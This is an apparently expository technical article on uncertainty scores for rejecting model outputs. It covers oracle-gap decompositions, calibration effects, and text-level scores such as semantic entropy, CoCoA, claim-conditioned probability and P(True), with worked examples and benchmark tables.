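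An exact split needs only two terms:

gap = (hindsight oracle's accuracy − probability oracle's accuracy) + ranking error

This follows from adding and subtracting the probability oracle's accuracy, and it is an intermediate line in Rabanser and Papernot's proof. In the example, the first term is 0.6 and the second is 0. In the earlier case with chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, the hindsight oracle has 100% accuracy at half coverage and the probability oracle has 75%. If a real score reaches 65%, 25 points of its 35-point gap are unavoidable and 10 come from ranking error.

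The exact split also changes the role of approximation error. If inputs fully determine their labels, even a weak model is either always right or always wrong on a given input. The two oracles then coincide, and the whole gap is ranking error, however weak the model is. The five sources are still worth investigating, but they do not form the "error budget" that the paper proposes, because their sizes do not add up to an upper bound on the gap.

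### Experiments on noise, capacity and shift

Rabanser and Papernot varied label noise directly in an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, each with its own label. They spread the points out until the crescents overlapped, and more overlap lowered the accuracy at a given coverage. They found the same pattern in photographs labelled by several people, by comparing the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels. The artificial data are better evidence about Bayes noise, because images that people disagree about may also be harder for a network in other ways.

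The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) tests the effect of model capacity by comparing a small convolutional network with two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using the largest output probability as the score. The average gap to the oracle over all coverages (E-AURC) was 0.086 for the small network, 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for WideResNet-50. The larger models came closer to their oracles, but their scores did not necessarily rank outputs better, because E-AURC also depends on accuracy.

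The gap grew sharply as the test images became less like the training images. CIFAR-10C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression, to standard test images at five levels of severity. The average gap was 0.004 on clean images, 0.015 at level 1, 0.046 at level 3 and 0.106 at level 5.

Lower accuracy explains some of this increase but probably not all of it. If the network was right on about 95% of clean images, which is typical for this dataset, a random score would have had an average gap of 0.049, and the real score's gap was about 8% of that. A random score's gap is at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so a score that stayed at 8% of the random level could not have a gap much above 0.03. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining increase, if any, is ranking error, because heavy blur also destroys information and can make an image truly ambiguous, which lowers the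 probability oracle's curve too.

### Why better calibration rarely closes the gap

A confidence score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. If a model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection. If it instead assigns 51% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, its confidence is badly calibrated but ranks answers as well as the hindsight oracle.

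Many calibration methods pass each score through a strictly increasing function, which preserves the order of the scores and so leaves the gap to the oracle unchanged. Some methods, such as histogram binning, create ties by giving all scores within a range the same value, and the system must then choose among those outputs at random. Rabanser's thesis lists a related binning method among ways to improve the ranking, but the October 2025 paper advises against histogram binning and cites a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which the method lowered AUROC.

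Temperature scaling is the most common calibration method. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the logits by one constant, T. The order of the classes for a given input stays the same, but the order of confidence across inputs can change. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

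| Input | Logits | Largest probability, T = 1 | Largest probability, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The leading class for input A has two moderately strong rivals, while the leading class for input B has one very close rival and one weak one. Raising the temperature strengthens A's rivals more than B's, so B becomes the more confident prediction. This cannot happen with only two classes, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two logits.

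Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are extremely rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But isolated ties don't necessarily make swaps rare, because a swap can last well beyond the tie. Inputs A and B tie at a temperature of about 1.7 and remain swapped at every higher one. The number of swaps depends on how many pairs cross between T = 1 and the chosen temperature, which only an experiment can show.

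Their experiment did find very little effect. It compared the largest probability, both with and without temperature scaling, to two methods that can change the ranking more. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples while the model learns. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. The table gives the thesis's CIFAR-100 results, with the average gap first and the calibration error second. Lower is better for both.

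| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but reduced its gap by only 0.001. The ensemble had a larger calibration error than the temperature-scaled network but reduced the gap by about a quarter. Some of that reduction may come from higher accuracy, since an ensemble changes the predictions as well as their order. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this problem for training methods that change both.

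### Testing whether the ranking could be better

One way to look for ranking error is to train a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the confidence score leaves out useful information. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to do this from the internal features of a ResNet-18 classifier, and measured how much lower its average squared error was than that of the classifier's own confidence.

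On CIFAR-10, the advantage changed little for any method during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for the plain and temperature-scaled classifiers but stayed nearly flat for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. These results fit the idea that ensembles produce better rankings. However, the paper plots the change in advantage since the first round of training, so a value near zero does not prove the advantage itself was zero.

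The paper also claims that if no second model has an advantage, the classifier is close to the oracle at every coverage. This can be true only of the probability oracle. If every prediction has a 0.5 chance of being right and the classifier assigns each one 50% confidence, nothing can predict its errors better, but at half coverage its accuracy is still 50 points below the hindsight oracle's.

Even for the probability oracle, the printed guarantee is too strong, because its proof drops a division by coverage. A correct version is easy to derive. Let s be the classifier's stated confidence and A the advantage of the best possible error predictor. The system keeps the outputs with the highest s, so the probability oracle's choice cannot have a higher total s. Its total p can be higher only where p and s differ, and the average difference is at most √A. Dividing by coverage gives

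ranking error at coverage c ≤ √A / c

With an advantage of 0.01, the ranking error is at most 20 percentage points at half coverage. At 10% coverage the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. There can therefore be serious errors among the most confident outputs even when the advantage is small.

### First results on language models

Rabanser and Papernot added a preliminary test of two language models, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. The score was the probability of the first answer token. On the smaller model, temperature scaling improved calibration but did not narrow the gap to the oracle, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies did both.

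The larger model had a smaller gap on both tests, and the paper concludes that greater capacity reduces the gap. The table also includes the gap for a random score, −a ln a, and the PRR, which is one minus the ratio of the model's gap to the random score's gap.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap of a random score | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.65 |
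| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.65 |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.65 |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.63 |

The larger model made fewer mistakes, but its PRR was no higher on either test, so its score achieved no greater share of the possible gain from rejection.

Another comparison divided the MMLU questions by how well human and model answers agreed. For the smaller model, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Since a random score's gap is at most 0.368, the PRR on the noisiest quarter cannot have been above 0.14. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to Bayes noise, but people and models can also disagree on hard questions that have clear answers. In that case a better score could in principle find many of the errors, and the low PRR would reflect poor ranking rather than a limit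 on how well any score could do.

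## How do the main uncertainty scores for text work?

The information a score uses limits how close it can come to the oracle. Some scores for text use only the probabilities the model computed while generating the output. Others use comparisons of several answers to the same request, the model's internal activity, or the model's reply when asked about its own answer.

A request-level score measures how uncertain the model is about a request, so every answer to that request gets the same score. An output-level score estimates the chance that a particular answer is right. Rejection requires an output-level score, although several popular scores are request-level.

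Suppose we ask a model "What is the capital of France?" and sample five answers, which are "Paris", "Paris.", "It is Paris", "Lyon" and "Paris" again. The table gives made-up probabilities for each answer's tokens, including the end marker as the last token.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (sampled twice) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| Paris. | 0.6, 0.2, 1 | 0.12 | 2.03 |
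| It is Paris | 0.25, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0.18 | 1.54 |
| Lyon | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.08 | 3.54 |

### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the sequence probability. For a request x and an output y of L tokens, it is

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

A low sequence probability P means high uncertainty, so the score is 1 − P or −ln P, which rank outputs identically. In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) interpret 1 − P as the expected loss when any difference between the output and a fresh sample from the model counts as an error. Differences in wording therefore count as much as differences in meaning. The right answer "Paris." has a sequence probability of 0.12, not far above the 0.08 of "Lyon", because the model gives most of its probability to other wordings of the same answer.

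The product also shrinks as an output gets longer. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × ln P(y | x))

This brings "It is Paris" close to "Paris" in the table. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that length normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. Averaging can also hide a single low-probability token. If one token has probability 0.1 and nineteen others have 0.99 each, the perplexity is 1.13, lower than that of any answer in the table, even if the low-probability token decides whether the answer is right.

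Such patterns are common because a model computes each probability as if everything it has already written were correct. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, give an example from Gemma 7B, a small open model. Asked which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States, the model began its answer with "Spanish", a token it gave a low probability. It then gave high probabilities to all the tokens that followed from this mistake.

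Mean token entropy uses the whole probability distribution at each position instead of only the chosen token's probability. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is zero if one token has all the probability and largest if all tokens are equally likely. The score is the average entropy over all positions in the output.

In the example, suppose one other token has the remaining probability of 0.05 at the first position, and after either city name the model gives 0.8 to the end marker and 0.2 to a full stop. The two entropies are 1.03 and 0.50, so "Paris" and "Lyon" both have a mean of 0.77. The score cannot separate them because the entropy at a position does not depend on which token the model picks there. The choice can affect only the entropies at later positions, which here are the same for both cities.

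All three scores need access to token probabilities but almost no extra computation. The LM-Polygraph benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues includes several relatives. Pointwise mutual information compares each token's probability with and without the request:

PMI score = (1/L) Σ ln [p(token | earlier tokens) / p(token | earlier tokens, request)]

The score based on pointwise mutual information is high when the request did little to make the output more likely. It requires a second pass through the model to compute the output's probability without the request. A conditional version starts from the average negative log-probability and adjusts for each token's probability without the request only at positions with high entropy. Rényi divergence and Fisher–Rao distance measure how far each token distribution is from one in which all tokens are equally likely. As printed, both formulas increase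 as the model becomes more certain, so their signs must be reversed to use them as uncertainty scores.

### Entropy over sampled answers

A single output shows little about what else the model might have written. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which Malinin and Gales proposed, draws K answers and averages their negative log-probabilities:

sampled entropy = −(1/K) Σ ln P(yₖ | x)

For the five answers, this is (0.73 + 2.12 + 1.71 + 2.53 + 0.73)/5 = 1.57. A normalised version uses each answer's average log-probability per token instead. Both versions count "Paris" and "It is Paris" as different outcomes, so a model that consistently gives the correct answer but varies its wording looks uncertain.

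Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model. They use ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute their entropy.

The formula is

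semantic entropy = −Σ P(C | x) ln P(C | x)

where the sum is over the groups C. In the example, the three wordings of "Paris" have a total probability of 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.78, counting the repeated answer once, and "Lyon" has 0.08. Rescaling gives 0.907 and 0.093, and the entropy is 0.31. Without grouping, the same calculation over the four distinct answers gives 1.15. Farquhar and colleagues normalise each answer's probability for length first, a step left out here for simplicity.

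If token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group. Four of the five answers mean Paris, so the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50, compared with 1.33 without grouping. LM-Polygraph uses a third estimator, which weights the logarithm of each group's total probability by its share of the samples. The name "semantic entropy" thus covers three different numbers:

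| Estimator | Over exact wordings | Over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-probability of the samples | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| Rescaled probabilities of distinct answers | 1.15 | 0.31 |
| Shares of the samples | 1.33 | 0.50 |

Grouping lowers the entropy in every row. In the last two rows, the reason is an exact identity:

entropy over wordings = entropy over meanings + average entropy of the wordings within each meaning

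With sample shares, the second term is 0.8 × 1.04 = 0.83, the difference between 1.33 and 0.50. This term measures the uncertainty about phrasing alone. Since it cannot be negative, grouping never raises the entropy.

The result depends on the grouping, which requires a model that can judge whether one answer implies another. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and also tested DeBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained for natural language inference (NLI). NLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The method compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. Grouping ten answers therefore means comparing 9 pairs if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison tests for implication in both directions.

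Mistakes in grouping change the score. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The procedure put the two versions in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although all three samples were correct. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, checked implication judgements by hand for 120 questions with answers averaging more than 20 tokens, and found about 36.7% of them unsatisfactory.

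Long texts are harder still, because two biographies of the same person can mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, added the original claim and computed the entropy. A claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. The method needs several extra generations for each claim.

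### Agreement between answers

A third family of scores uses similarities between the sampled answers instead of probabilities. It needs only the text, so it also works with models available only through an online service. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes the common procedure, which is to sample m answers, compute the similarity of every pair on a scale from 0 to 1, and summarise the resulting matrix.

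The similarity measure that takes the least compute is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It gives "Paris" and "It is Paris" a similarity of only 1/3, but gives "It is Paris" and "It is not Paris" 3/4, even though they contradict each other. An NLI model handles both cases better. Lin and colleagues use either its probability that one answer implies the other, or one minus its probability that they contradict each other, and average the results for the two orders of the answers.

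In the example, suppose the similarity is 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. In the order sampled, the matrix is

| | Paris | Paris. | It is Paris | Lyon | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Paris.** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **It is Paris** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Lyon** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paris** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest summary is the number of semantic sets, which is 2 here. It is always a whole number, so many requests get the same score. It also ignores how many answers each set contains.

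The degree of an answer is the sum of its row. It is 4 for each "Paris" answer and 1 for "Lyon". The degree matrix D has these sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it provides both kinds of score:

uncertainty about the request = (m² − sum of all degrees)/m² = (25 − 17)/25 = 0.32

confidence in answer j = degree of j/m = 0.8 for "Paris", 0.2 for "Lyon"

The first score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. The second is the average similarity between one answer and every answer in the sample.

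The graph Laplacian treats the answers as points in a network, with similarities as the strengths of the links. For a similarity matrix W and the identity matrix I, it is

Laplacian = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

If all similarities are 0 or 1 and the groups are cleanly separated, the number of zero eigenvalues of this matrix equals the number of groups. Lin and colleagues make this count continuous by summing max(0, 1 − λ) over all eigenvalues λ. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the score is 2. Partial agreement lowers the score gradually, so if the NLI model instead gave "Paris" and "Lyon" a similarity of 0.1, the score would fall to 1.69. This score has no output-level version.

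Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the answers. With two eigenvectors, each "Paris" answer lies at (0.5, 0) and "Lyon" at (0, 1), so the average position is (0.4, 0.2). The distance from that average is 0.22 for each "Paris" answer and 0.89 for "Lyon". A larger distance means lower confidence in that answer. The request-level score is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 1.0 here.

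Two older scores compare the exact words of the answers. Lexical similarity is the average word overlap over all pairs of answers. Label probability is the share of the most common answer, which in the example is two out of five if the wording must match exactly.

All these scores depend on variation between samples. If the model always picks its most likely token, every sample is the same and each score indicates perfect agreement. The scores also cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time.

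### Why rejection needs a score for the output

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of score with a model that predicts a number in the form of a bell curve. The variance of the curve measures uncertainty about the request. The distance of a particular prediction from the centre, in standard deviations, measures how doubtful that prediction is.

An operator who rejects outputs needs the second measure, because they must decide whether to release a particular answer. The semantic entropy is 0.31 whichever of the five samples the system releases, so, like a question-only score, it cannot distinguish "Paris" from "Lyon". The degree-based confidence is 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "Lyon", so a threshold between those values rejects only the wrong answer.

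A system usually releases an answer with a high probability under the model. That answer tends to belong to the largest group, in which case a request-level score is almost as informative as an output-level one. But the most likely wording does not always express the most likely meaning. Suppose "Lyon" has a probability of 0.3 and four wordings of "Paris" have 0.175 each. A search for the most probable answer returns "Lyon", although the model gives 70% of its probability to Paris. The semantic entropy is 0.61 whichever answer the system releases. A score that compares the released answer with the samples would show that "Lyon" is in the minority.

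Lin and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions by grading 20 sampled answers to each question. Output-level versions of degree and eccentricity generally gave better rejection curves than the request-level versions, but not always. For Llama 2 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the output-level degree score had an area under the accuracy curve of 89.75, compared with 90.18 for the request-level one. In their CoCoA experiments, Vashurin and colleagues found that agreement between the released output and the samples predicted quality more reliably than average agreement among all the samples. The argument for output-level scores is stronger than the evidence on how much they help, because the benefit depends on how often a system releases an answer that most of its own samples contradict.

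### Combining probability with agreement

Probabilities are sensitive to wording, and agreement scores don't use the model's estimate of how likely each answer is. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), by Duan and colleagues, combines probabilities and agreement at the level of both tokens and whole answers.

The first part, TokenSAR, gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. In the answer "density of an object", the word "density" carries most of the information, but "of" can contribute most of the measured uncertainty. Duan and colleagues delete each token in turn and use a sentence-similarity model to measure how much the meaning changes. A token's relevance R is one minus the similarity before and after deletion. They rescale the relevances to sum to one and compute

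TokenSAR = −Σ R(token) × ln p(token)

If all tokens are equally relevant, this is the logarithm of perplexity.

The second part, SentSAR, raises the probability of an answer if it resembles other probable answers:

SentSAR = −(1/K) Σₖ ln [P(yₖ) + (1/t) Σⱼ≠ₖ g(yₖ, yⱼ) P(yⱼ)]

Here g is the similarity of two answers, and t is a constant that Duan and colleagues set to 0.001. This value multiplies the agreement term by 1,000, so agreement usually affects the score far more than the answer's own probability does. With the similarities from the example, the contribution of the first "Paris" falls from 0.73 to −6.66, while that of "Lyon" stays at 2.53. The full SAR score replaces each P in this formula with exp(−TokenSAR). SAR is a request-level score because it averages over all samples, whereas TokenSAR applied to the released answer is an output-level score.

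CoCoA, short for Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches, scores the released output y directly:

CoCoA = u(y) × (1/M) Σᵢ [1 − s(y, yᵢ)]

The first factor, u, can be any probability-based uncertainty, such as 1 − P, perplexity or mean token entropy. The second is the average dissimilarity between the output and M sampled answers. In the example, with u = 1 − P, the score is 0.52 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "Paris", 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "Paris." and 0.92 × 0.8 = 0.74 for "Lyon". With 1 − P alone, "Paris." and "Lyon" had nearly the same score, 0.88 and 0.92.

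The formula comes from minimum Bayes risk, a method for choosing the output with the lowest expected loss compared with other possible outputs. If the loss is 1 for any difference in wording, the expected loss is 1 − P. If the loss is one minus the similarity, the expected loss is the average dissimilarity. CoCoA multiplies this average by u. The derivation explains why CoCoA uses these two factors but does not prove that multiplying them gives the best ranking. The evidence for multiplying them comes from experiments by Vashurin and colleagues, in which adding them worked less well. Because CoCoA multiplies the factors, the score is zero whenever all samples match the output exactly, however low the output's probability.

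CoCoA requires extra samples, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it may take too much computation where response time is critical. The paper also calls CoCoA a strong upper bound on what scores for an already trained model can achieve, though only the probability oracle sets a mathematical limit.

CoCoA Light, a version that needs less computation, avoids sampling when the system is in use. Instead, a small neural network predicts the dissimilarity factor from the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. The network learns from a set of requests for which the factor was computed in the usual way. This training needs no reference answers, because the factor is computed from the model's own outputs.

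### Ignoring choices that do not affect the claim

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes irrelevant uncertainty without sampling new answers. Suppose a model writes "The Louvre opened in 1793", having assigned a probability of 0.5 to "1793", 0.1 to "1794" and 0.4 to "Paris" as the next token after "in". The chosen token's probability is only 0.5, largely because the model could have given a place instead of a date.

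CCP replaces the token with each of its most likely alternatives. An NLI model then compares each altered version with the original. Alternatives that preserve the claim count as support, those that contradict it count against it, and CCP drops the rest:

CCP(token) = probability of supporting options / probability of supporting and contradicting options

The chosen token counts as support. "1794" contradicts the claim, while "Paris" neither implies nor contradicts it and is left out, so the result is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. A claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of these values over its tokens.

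Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) scores individual claims, so a system can flag one doubtful claim and keep the rest of a long answer. Sequence probability, perplexity, token entropy and pointwise mutual information can also be computed over the tokens of one claim, but they still include uncertainty about wording. CCP needs the most likely alternatives at every position and one natural language inference (NLI) comparison for each alternative. It is an output-level score, and its accuracy depends on the NLI model's judgements.

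### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True). The model first proposes an answer and then judges whether that answer is true or false. The uncertainty score is

1 − P("True" | request, answer)

The probability comes from the model's token distribution, not from the text it writes. The Anthropic researchers found that self-evaluation improved when the model saw several of its own samples before judging one of them. Farquhar and colleagues used this version, listing all the sampled answers before the one being judged. They also included up to 20 solved examples showing whether earlier answers were right. These examples improve performance but require labelled data.

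P(True) is an output-level score. Vazhentsev and colleagues estimate that rerunning the model to compute it roughly doubles generation time, and the version with several samples needs more compute. If the token probabilities are hidden, a user can repeatedly ask the model whether its output is true and count how often it replies "True".

Stated confidence requires even less access. The model writes a number or a phrase such as "very likely", which the system converts to a number. In the versions included in LM-Polygraph, the model states its confidence together with the answer, in reply to a separate message, or after step-by-step reasoning. In some versions, it gives several guesses, each with its own confidence. Stating the confidence adds anywhere from a few tokens to another full reply. If the model uses only a few different values, many outputs get the same score.

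### Density of hidden states

Density scores measure how unusual a request or output is compared with the model's training data. The standard method averages the hidden states of the request or the output into one list of numbers, h. It fits a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to the same lists for training examples. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

MD = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

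If h were a single number, this would be the square of its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, so a value three standard deviations away would score 9. The covariance matrix extends this to many dimensions and accounts for numbers that vary together.

Some texts are unusual by any standard. To account for this, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which Ren and colleagues used in their tests of selective generation, takes a text's distance from the training data and subtracts its distance from a large general collection of text. A text that scores 9 against the training data and 8 against the general collection has a relative distance of 1. Robust density estimation instead reduces the number of dimensions, then estimates the covariance with a method that is less sensitive to outliers. Hybrid uncertainty quantification combines the rankings from a density score and a probability-based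 score.

These scores need hidden states and training examples, but no reference answers, and they take little computation once the distribution is fitted. They can detect requests unlike anything in the training data, such as the Reddit stories that Ren and colleagues gave to a model trained to summarise BBC news. But unfamiliarity is only indirect evidence of an error, because a model can fail on a difficult question about a familiar subject and correctly answer an unusual but easy one.

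### Predictors trained on graded answers

All the scores so far use a signal that is expected to correlate with errors, whereas a trained predictor learns the connection from examples. Farquhar and colleagues built a simple one by running a language model on questions with known answers, grading its replies and recording its final hidden state. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the probability of a correct reply from that state. They used 400 training questions per dataset.

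P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an earlier version from the Anthropic paper. It predicts whether a model can answer a question, without using any particular answer as input, so it is a request-level score. A predictor that also takes the answer as input gives an output-level score. With enough data and a suitable training objective, that score approaches the true probability that the answer is correct given the predictor's inputs, which is what the probability oracle uses.

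Trainable attention-based dependency (TAD), the method of Vazhentsev and colleagues, addresses the false confidence that follows an early mistake. For each token, it combines two cases, one in which the previous token was right and one in which it was wrong:

chance token is right = p × q + G × (1 − q)

Here q is the estimated chance that the previous token was right, and p is the probability the language model gave the current token. G is the chance that the current token is right if the previous one was wrong. The language model does not provide G, so a small regression model predicts it from p, q and the attention weights, which show how strongly the language model drew on the previous token. If q is 0.3, p is 0.95 and G is 0.1, the result is 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355, which is far below p because the previous token was probably wrong.

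In the simplest training set-up, a token counts as right if it appears anywhere in the reference answer. This is crude because a correct synonym counts as wrong and a common word such as "the" usually counts as right. The training target's formula divides by 1 − q, which is zero whenever the previous token counted as right, so any implementation has to adjust or skip those cases. A second set-up also takes into account how well the whole answer agrees with the reference.

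Trained predictors take little compute to run, but they need graded answers to train on and can fail on new kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that their regression predictor did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

### What each score needs

| Score | Access and data | Extra work in use | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | Output |
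| Mean token entropy | Full token distributions | Almost none | Output |
| Pointwise mutual information | Token probabilities | One pass without the request | Output |
| Sampled entropy | Token probabilities | Several samples | Request |
| Semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities optional | Several samples and implication checks | Request |
| Semantic sets, Laplacian eigenvalues | Text | Several samples and pairwise comparisons | Request |
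| Degree, eccentricity | Text | Several samples and pairwise comparisons | Either |
| SAR | Token probabilities | Several samples, comparisons for each token and pair | Request |
| CoCoA | Token probabilities | Several samples, each compared with the output | Output |
| CoCoA Light | Token probabilities, hidden states, ungraded training requests | One small network | Output |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Most likely token alternatives | NLI checks at each position | Output or claim |
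| P(True) | Token probabilities, or repeated replies | At least one more pass | Output |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or another reply | Output |
| Hidden-state density | Hidden states, training examples | A distance calculation | Either |
| Trained predictor | Hidden states or attention, graded answers | One small model | Either |

Published ratings of how much compute these methods need are hard to compare. LM-Polygraph rates the degree matrix as high, while *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey by Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), rates it as medium. The survey's high group includes methods that train several complete models, and generating a few extra samples takes little compute by comparison.

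With two A100 graphics processors, Duan and colleagues needed 5.28 seconds to compute an entropy from five samples and 6.78 seconds to compute semantic entropy, which also groups the samples by meaning. Sampling therefore took most of the time, and the grouping added 28%. SentSAR with only two samples took 2.64 seconds, so the number of samples can affect the running time more than the choice of formula.

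## Which scores come closest to the oracle on text?

Extra samples are worth generating only if they produce a better ranking than sequence probability, which takes almost no extra compute. Whether they do depends mainly on the task. On answers a few characters long, sequence probability comes about as close to the hindsight oracle as any other score. On longer outputs, such as translations, summaries and worked solutions, scores that compare several samples usually come closer. On some tasks almost every score does badly, and ranking answers by token count works better than most of the scores.

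### Speech recognition and translation

Malinin and Gales published one of the earlier comparisons in 2020. They trained a group of six speech recognisers and, for each of two language pairs, a group of ten translation models. The models in a group differed only in their random starting weights. For each request, they averaged the token probabilities of a group's models to produce one output, then ranked the outputs by each of several scores. The table gives the PRR on the replacement curve.

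| Test set | Average negative log-probability per token | Mean token entropy | Best measure of disagreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Meetings | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| English to German | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| English to French | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first score, the logarithm of perplexity, came closest to the oracle on all five test sets. It got 66% to 72% of the oracle's gain on speech but only 39% to 46% on translation. Entropy did worse because it also counts the probabilities of tokens the system did not write. This matters more in translation, where a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways.

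Malinin and Gales attribute the poorer results on translation to how the translations are graded. Word error rate measures mistakes in a transcript directly, but their translation grade, BLEU, measures word overlap with a reference translation. A good translation in different words gets a low grade, so an uncertainty score is penalised for correctly rating it as certain. They suggest comparing uncertainty scores with human judgements instead.

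Meetings and translation had similar oracle curves, but the PRR on meetings was still 0.67, so the shape of the curve does not explain the difference. The experiment can't separate poor grading from real difficulty. Even with a perfect grader, a translation model that divides its probability among many good wordings could give a correct one a low probability.

### How output length changes the ranking

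The LM-Polygraph benchmark, which Vashurin and colleagues published in March 2025, covers more tasks. Its main tests used two open models without instruction tuning, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The models answered trivia, reading comprehension and multiple-choice exam questions, solved school maths problems, summarised news articles, and translated from French and German.

Vashurin and colleagues pooled the outputs and divided them by length into seven groups of about equal size. They graded the outputs with AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another. The table gives the PRR for each group, with lengths in characters.

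| Length | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | Sampled entropy | Semantic entropy | SAR | Word overlap between samples | Degree matrix, entailment | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | −0.51 |
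| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

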